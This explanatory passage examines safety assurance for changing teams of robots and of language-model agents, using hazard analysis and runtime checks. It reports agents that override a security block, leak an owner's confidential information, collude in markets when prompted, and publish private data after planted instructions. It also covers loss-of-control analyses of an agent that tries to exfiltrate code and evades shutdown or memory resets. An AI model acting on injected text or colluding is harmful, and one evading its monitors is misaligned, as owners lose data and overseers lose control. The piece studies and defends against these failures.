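*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) applied conditional certificates to three search-and-rescue drones, in the field and in simulation. Each drone's certificate combined its navigation accuracy with estimates of the reliability of its motors, communications and battery. Depending on the result, the drone could continue, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. A certificate for the whole mission then determined whether the drones could finish as planned, whether the remaining drones should take over some tasks, or whether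 the mission could not be completed.

In one scenario, a drone's battery overheated and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the new system, the drone returned at once for a replacement. With it, the drone finished the mission, which raised availability from 80% to about 91%. But the drone was allowed to fly until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, so it completed more work at a high risk of falling on someone. A safety case for these drones would need a much lower threshold, which might eliminate the gain in availability.

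The drones were part of SESAME, an EU project on teams of robots. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, reports that industrial evaluations showed "significant improvements" for engineers, but gives no figures.

More test data come from robots made of modules that split and merge, so the machine's membership changes as it works. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) presents a method for certifying which configurations can do a task. Unsafe commitments occurred in 0.95% of 1,050 test episodes, or about ten, below the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance. In difficult cases, the method certified 95.3% of the capable choices, compared with 84.7% for an earlier method, and wrongly certified far fewer incapable ones. This is good evidence that certificates can keep up with rapid changes in membership, but one unsafe commitment in a hundred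 episodes would be far too many for haulers that can kill people.

Road trials have tested a smaller part of the idea. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Sensor source matters* describes automated research vehicles that send details of their sensors' type and quality along with the data. In October 2025, the institute and Bosch demonstrated this for a left turn at an urban junction. A receiving vehicle could, for example, give more weight to a lidar report than to a radar one. In the invented quarry, such details would let site control distinguish a position measured to within a metre from one that might be off by 15 metres.

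### Whether an approval can have conditions

Regulators would have to accept an approval whose content changes during operation. Trapp wrote in 2015 that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, prohibited moving software to other hardware after a fault. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), Schneider, Reich and colleagues found that safety standards still gave too little guidance on automated systems that cooperate. CORDIS's *Building trust in autonomous mobility* describes CERTAIN, an EU project working with regulators on assessing connected vehicles throughout their service, with four real-world use cases.

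A regulator could also widen its approval in stages. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes approving each use for a particular context, then revising the list of approvals as evidence accumulates. In the quarry, the first approval might cover one hauler in dry weather, with a second hauler or rain added later. The paper cites the US Food and Drug Administration's procedures as proof that such an approach can work, but notes that they do not transfer directly to autonomous machines. Staged approval suits a group whose members change slowly. It would help little when unfamiliar vehicles meet for ten seconds at a junction, which is the situation conditional certificates are meant for.

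### The objection from runtime surprise

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that even careful analysis before operation cannot be enough, because software and surroundings change, members come to interpret the same situation differently, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In Harel's view, STPA wrongly assumes that analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios during design.

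One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident at Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit, which reset it, and the unit then gave its own position instead of the target's. Harel proposes defining a limited set of scenarios and giving all members a shared record of the current one. Each member may do only what suits that scenario. When the scenario changes, normal work pauses until every member has confirmed the change. If nobody can tell which scenario applies, the group goes into a safe mode.

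The example supports the objection less than it seems to. The reset surprised the people using the unit, but its designers could have known what the unit did after a battery change. An analyst who considered what the command "send coordinates" would do after a reset could have found the hazard beforehand. Many surprises in operation are foreseeable in this way, and more thorough analysis would reduce them.

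Analysts also do not have to foresee every cause of a hazard to prevent it. If a monitor stops B whenever A is on the invented ramp, it does not matter why B started to move. An unforeseen event is more dangerous when it makes the monitor fail, for instance by making A's position report wrong, or when it creates a hazard that nobody listed.

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) classify the changes a system makes to itself by how much anyone can show about them in advance. This classification makes it possible to say where the objection applies most. The paper's examples are invented.

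| Type of change | What engineers can show beforehand | Quarry example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It does not affect safety | Site control changes the layout of its production report |
| I | Every option is safe in all conditions | Site control chooses any speed limit up to 5 metres per second while the sensors work |
| II | Each option is safe in stated conditions, which the system checks first | Site control allows 8 metres per second when both haulers can detect each other at 60 metres |
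| III | The options are unknown or cannot be shown to be safe | The haulers invent a new way to pass each other |

The objection is strongest for type III. A company can avoid much of the problem by refusing such changes wherever safety is at stake, though it gives up some flexibility. The objection still applies to type II because the system may check the wrong conditions, as the fog example shows.

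Harel's remedy also depends on foresight, since somebody has to define the scenarios and the safe mode beforehand. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which tested a safety supervisor on one inspection robot, points out that a robot may stop in a hazardous place. Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco while they waited. Harel accepts that the proposal still has to be formalised and tested empirically. The objection is right that no list of hazards can be proved complete, but that is a reason to monitor the assumptions during operation as well as analyse them beforehand.

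### Secret designs, uneven evidence and the final signature

Conditional certificates let a hauler firm keep its design secret, since the other members see only its guarantees and demands. The main difficulty is checking that functions are independent. Trapp's method traces every service that two supposedly separate functions depend on, through all the members involved, and fails the check if anything appears in both traces. This would expose a shared radio network, but it would miss two positioning receivers with the same faulty software unless the firms listed their parts in enough detail to show it. An independent assessor could compare both parts lists in confidence and tell the quarry company only whether they overlap.

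Owners may also supply very different amounts of evidence. Suppose A has made 10,000 trips without a braking fault and B only 300. By the 3/*n* rule, the company can claim a fault rate below 3 in 10,000 for A but only below 1 in 100 for B. Any claim that needs both haulers to brake is therefore about as weak as the one for B, and another 10,000 trips by A would hardly improve it. Trapp's certificates attach a level of confidence to each guarantee, so site control could keep B on its own until B's record improves. B's owner would then be held back by the missing evidence and have a reason to supply it.

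Each firm can sign for its own hauler but not for the pair. Schneider and colleagues suggest that one member should organise each joint task and take responsibility for the whole while it lasts. In their version of the tractor and baler example, the manufacturers agree that the maker of the baling application takes this role. In the invented quarry, it would be the quarry company, which runs site control and can refuse to let a hauler work. The company should sign for the top claim and the interactions, and name the person who can withdraw that signature. If no member organises the task, as when strangers' vehicles meet on a road, nobody can sign for the group, and an outside authority would have to set the rules.

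### Changes that should reopen the assessment

Keeping a quarry's safety case valid can take a lot of work because the site can change from one day to the next. The SUCCESS team found that after the site was rearranged, analysts would have to revisit the complete control structure and search again for unsafe commands.

The company can reduce the work by recording which claims depend on which facts. During a review, the group can continue under guarantees that the change does not affect. In the invented quarry, that might mean running A alone while an assessor examines B's new software. These changes should trigger a review:

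- **A member joins, leaves or returns after a repair.** Match every assumption to a guarantee again, and check that the refuge and the recovery staff can still cope.
- **An owner changes brakes, sensors or software.** Repeat that member's tests and recalculate every distance and time that depends on them.
- **Somebody gains or loses a command, or two controllers get a new link.** Redraw the control structure and redo the tables of command combinations and orders.
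- **The site changes its roads, maps, speed limits or working weather.** Check stopping distances, sensor ranges and the simulation.
- **Members begin to share a network, clock, map or supplier.** Repeat the search for single faults that could disable several protections.
- **A member falls back to a weaker guarantee more often than expected.** Find out why, and check whether the changes of speed are themselves causing danger.
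- **Near misses differ from the prediction by more than chance would explain.** Look for the missing cause before adjusting the model.
- **A member gets a new owner, or the company loses its power to refuse haulers.** Decide again who can impose each constraint and who signs for the whole.

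## Assessing teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, chooses each step. Unlike the quarry's haulers, it has no known stopping distance or short list of commands. The model reads its instructions and the record so far, then either answers or calls a tool, such as a payment service, a database or another agent. The program adds the tool's result to the record, and the model reads it all again. These agents can delegate tasks, share tools and act for different owners.

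*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate owners and private files had to work together. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work to contract negotiation, and the models were as recent as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The paper identifies 20 types of failure, several of which match problems in the invented quarry.

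| What carries over | Invented quarry | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the control structure | The operator and site control have no link | A lead agent reports a document as missing without asking the agent that holds it |
| Unclear authority | Two controllers may send the same hauler | A security agent answers "BLOCK" to a malicious software package, but the release agent ships it anyway |
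| Commands in an unsafe order | Site control releases B before A has left the ramp | A lead agent files the final document before another agent has replied |
| Stale information | Site control relies on an old position report | An agent acts on an approval that has lapsed |

Agents also changed tasks when they delegated them, for example by dropping a price ceiling. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim unless the system enforced the check. Other agents did much of the sorting and people checked the important cases, so the study is better evidence of which failures occur than of how often they occur.

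### Two agents and one daily limit

A hypothetical online shop allows no more than $10,000 to leave its account in a day, because it needs the rest for wages. A purchasing agent pays for stock and a refund agent pays customers back, each with a limit of $6,000 a day. The managers accepted that the two limits add up to $12,000, because heavy purchases and heavy refunds rarely fall on the same day.

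By one afternoon, each agent has paid out $4,000. The purchasing agent then pays $1,500 for stock, bringing its total to $5,500, and the refund agent pays customers $1,200, bringing its total to $5,200. Each agent is within its limit, but the shop has paid out $10,700. Either payment alone would have been safe, as with the two commands on the quarry's ramp.

A $5,000 limit on each agent would enforce the rule but would block $5,500 of purchases on a day with no refunds. The shop could instead let each agent look up the day's total before paying, but this fails if both look before either payment appears in it. The shop needs a check that reads the total and reserves the money in one uninterruptible step.

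| Event | Each agent checks for itself | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent requests $1,500 | It sees a total of $8,000, expects $9,500 and pays | The check reserves $1,500, which raises the total to $9,500 |
| The refund agent requests $1,200 a moment later | It still sees $8,000, expects $9,200 and pays | The check finds that the total would be $10,700 and refuses |
| Result | The shop pays out $10,700 | The shop pays out $9,500, and a person deals with the refunds |

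The check approves a request only if

paid today + reserved + requested ≤ $10,000

A short conventional program can control the agents' payments without a language model, provided that only this program can send payments to the bank. If the bank's reply goes missing, the money must stay reserved until somebody finds out whether the payment went through. Each payment request also needs its own number, so that an agent that retries it does not pay twice. Repetition is a real problem for these agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from working systems that includes runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

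The shop should keep the individual limits too. Because each agent can take at most $6,000, the other always has at least $4,000 left. Without those limits, a morning of heavy purchasing could leave nothing for refunds, and withholding a refund can also cause harm.

### Deriving rules for tool calls

The shop's check works because it sits between the agents and the bank. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive other rules that a program can enforce at the same point. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why, disclosing private medical information even though no tool has failed and nobody has attacked the system.

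The analyst first lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values. For a calendar agent, this includes the other people at the meeting. The analyst then reverses those values to identify possible losses, such as a breach of the user's privacy, looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, and writes a requirement against it. Finally, the analyst turns each requirement into a rule about tool calls. For example, no email may contain data that is private from its recipient, and after every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each person attending.

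A program outside the agent would intercept each call. Depending on the rules, it could allow the call, block it, require another call to follow, or ask the user. To apply the privacy rule, the program needs labels showing which data are private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring these labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

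They tested a model of this design with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found a leak when the model lacked the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This result covers only a small model of one narrow agent, and the program that would enforce the rules on real tools was still only planned. The result also depends on correct labels, because the rules would let the email through if a tool labelled the medical appointment as public.

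The calendar's rules apply to one agent's calls, but the shop's limit depends on the calls of two agents, so both agents' requests have to go through the same checker. Messages between agents also need checks. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed, rule-based checks at each handover, such as whether a message contains every required field. This check could catch an omitted price ceiling if the ceiling had its own field, but not if it were a sentence in the middle of a long instruction.

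### What differs from a hauler

The quarry's two controllers and two commands gave 16 combinations, which an analyst could list in full. An analyst can't list everything an agent that writes emails might do, because it can promise, request or disclose almost anything. Giving the agent fewer and narrower tools reduces the possibilities, but a narrow tool can still have unexpected uses. Suppose a supplier offers the invented shop 30 days' credit. The purchasing agent could order $9,000 of stock without any money leaving the account that day. The shared check covers only payments, so it would not stop the order, and the bill would arrive a month later. To prevent this, the shop has to count money when an agent commits it, rather than when the bank sends it.

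Commands and data also reach a language model through the same channel. A position report cannot order a hauler to move, but everything a language model reads is text, and any of it may affect what the model does next. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which planted instructions led an agent to publish private data. An analyst should therefore treat each feedback arrow into a language model as a possible command arrow. In the shop's diagram, customers would become controllers of the refund agent, though nobody gave them that authority. The refund agent's limit would cap the damage from a deceptive message at $6,000 a day but would not prevent it.

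An agent's behaviour can also change even if its tools and authority stay the same. In the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, whether agents contacted each other depended heavily on whether they were told in the task description that another agent held the missing documents. Adding agents to a team often disrupted the routing of work that had previously succeeded. A test result therefore applies only to the model version, instructions and team that were tested. The company should record all three in the assurance case and treat a change to any of them as it would treat new brakes on a hauler.

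### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose three agents answer the same question and the majority decides. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the extra copies add expense without improving accuracy. Real teams fall between these two cases.

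*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,300 tasks in which agents debated an answer. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 of them. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Teams that used a single model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but recovered from mistakes less often, which the researchers think may reflect shared blind spots. Letting the agents look up sources helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

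In the study, 94.9% of the 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round contained a failure to recover from a mistake. This figure is not very informative, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Errors of reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents kept to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Agents with the right answer but in the minority were also overruled more often than they changed the result. These results suggest that agreement between agents is weak evidence unless they have checked different sources, whereas *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus as the way to achieve reliability.

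A false input that every agent reads is especially harmful. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of team, using three models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points from errors in the shared input. The quarry's shared survey has the same weakness, and a dependency table can expose it in both cases.

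Yu and colleagues also measured how each agent responds to errors and combined these responses along the path of the work, much as engineers combine indices for connected reactors. They used the result to predict how the teams would rank in susceptibility, and the predictions were good, with a correlation of about 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking). In another test, they disabled some of the agents' functions, which reduced accuracy to about 17%. Repairing the one agent that their method identified raised accuracy to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. This study and the debate study used fairly small models, mostly on questions with known answers, so neither shows how often the best current agents fail at office work.

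Errors can also build up along a chain. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions about them correctly. After eight rewrites it could answer fewer than 60%, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably lose less. But even if each step preserved 99% of the facts, about 8% would be gone after eight steps.

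### Whose losses count

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should compete. The invented shop's overspending is miscoordination. Conflict and collusion are harder to analyse with a single list of losses, because what harms one owner may benefit another.

In one negotiation studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a supplier's agent and a client's agent agreed on $24,000 in compensation for a service failure. The agreement passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct. An analyst whose only listed loss was "the parties fail to reach a valid agreement" would have found nothing wrong. The analysis needs to list each owner's losses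 separately, and somebody has to check each agent against its own owner's instructions.

Some models colluded in almost every simulated market when their instructions encouraged it, while others consistently refused. No model colluded without that encouragement. A competition regulator would therefore learn little from testing one model with one set of instructions.

Taxonomies of failure can help analysts look for causes they have missed, but the percentages they report are a poor basis for setting priorities. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. In an earlier version, based on just over 200 runs, these groups accounted for about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures. *Maat* leaves out the frequencies of individual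 types because they changed between versions. People also disagree about which step in a run failed. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses categories from MAST, three trained annotators all chose the same step in only 74% of cases.

### STPA inside an AI company

The two most detailed hazard analyses concern agents that AI companies use for their own research and programming. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) modelled an agent that runs experiments on a company's confidential code and whose trustworthiness is unknown. The control structure includes the agent, the programs that monitor it, a human auditor, and the teams that can shut it down. Mylius listed six losses and traced one, the theft of intellectual property, through one of 18 hazards to four unsafe control actions and their causes.

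In one unsafe action, the responsible team detects an attempt to send data out but shuts the agent down too late. This may happen because there is pressure to finish the research and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, a command to reset the agent's memory does not take full effect. The software that sends the command receives no confirmation, so it continues as if the reset had worked. Both causes can be identified without knowing what happens inside the language model, and testing the model alone would not reveal them.

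Mylius analysed a published scenario rather than a working system, and recommends a trial with a real developer's information. Nobody compared the results with those of a second team using another method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. As evidence of the effort required, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is only indirect evidence about AI agents.

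In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a programming agent at a hypothetical but typical AI company. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. They used three methods, each suited to a different question.

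| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA, which analyses early design documents | Does the published plan assign every necessary responsibility? | The documents name someone who may widen an agent's use, but nobody who may narrow it |
| STPA | How could the controls fail to keep the system safe? | A correct order to stop the agent arrives too late because approval takes too long or a warning is delayed |
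| FRAM, which studies normal variation in everyday work | Could the controls weaken even if they work as designed? | The company installs a new model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one |

The STPA part had three controllers, seven control actions and eight hazards. From these, the team produced about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types. Several match the quarry's problems, such as a controller acting on stale information. The FRAM part added the risk that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code will confirm the explanation instead of examining the code independently.

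Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so a responsibility missing from those documents may still exist inside a real company. They did not rank the hazards, because they had no data on how often each might occur, and they expect that other analysts would draw the system differently. STPA needed little adaptation. FRAM normally assumes that machines vary little, an assumption the team had to drop for language models. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, which limits what it can show about an untrustworthy agent.

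A language model also generated the loss scenarios, and a second copy of the same model grouped them, with people checking the results. This saves work, but two copies of one model could miss the same scenario. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and results that mix different model versions with no indication that they do. Its remedies are principles, each enforced at a specific point in the tool's code.

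### Whether opaque agents defeat the methods

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to doubt that language-model agents can be verified as critical systems traditionally are, by comparing a model of the system's behaviour with a specification. Nobody has such a model for a neural network, and when the output is ordinary language, there may be no objective test of whether it is correct, so only statistical testing remains. Like Harel, Sifakis and colleagues also doubt that analysts can find every cause of risk during design. They favour assurance during operation, and designs that combine AI with conventional components.

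This is a serious objection to any claim that an analyst has proved an agent safe. It is much weaker against the shop's spending check, which never has to predict what either agent will do, and against any other constraint that an outside program can decide from definite facts, such as an amount, a recipient, an expiry date or the order of two calls. STPA and the search for unsafe combinations carry over well to these constraints, because they show where the check has to go and which agents must share it. Sifakis and colleagues themselves prefer assurance during operation, which points to the same kind of design.

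The methods carry over less well when a constraint depends on meaning. The shop's check can enforce the $10,000 daily limit, but it cannot determine whether a customer deserves a refund. Analysts using STPA can identify "pays a refund that the customer is not owed" as an unsafe action and trace possible causes, but the shop still has to rely on the model's judgement or a person's. By the 3/*n* rule, staff would need to review about 3,000 randomly chosen refunds without finding a mistake to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and start again whenever the shop changed the model or its instructions. If the model changed every three months, staff would have to review more than 30 refunds a day to finish before the next change. The shop might do better to let the agent pay small refunds by itself and send the large ones to a person.
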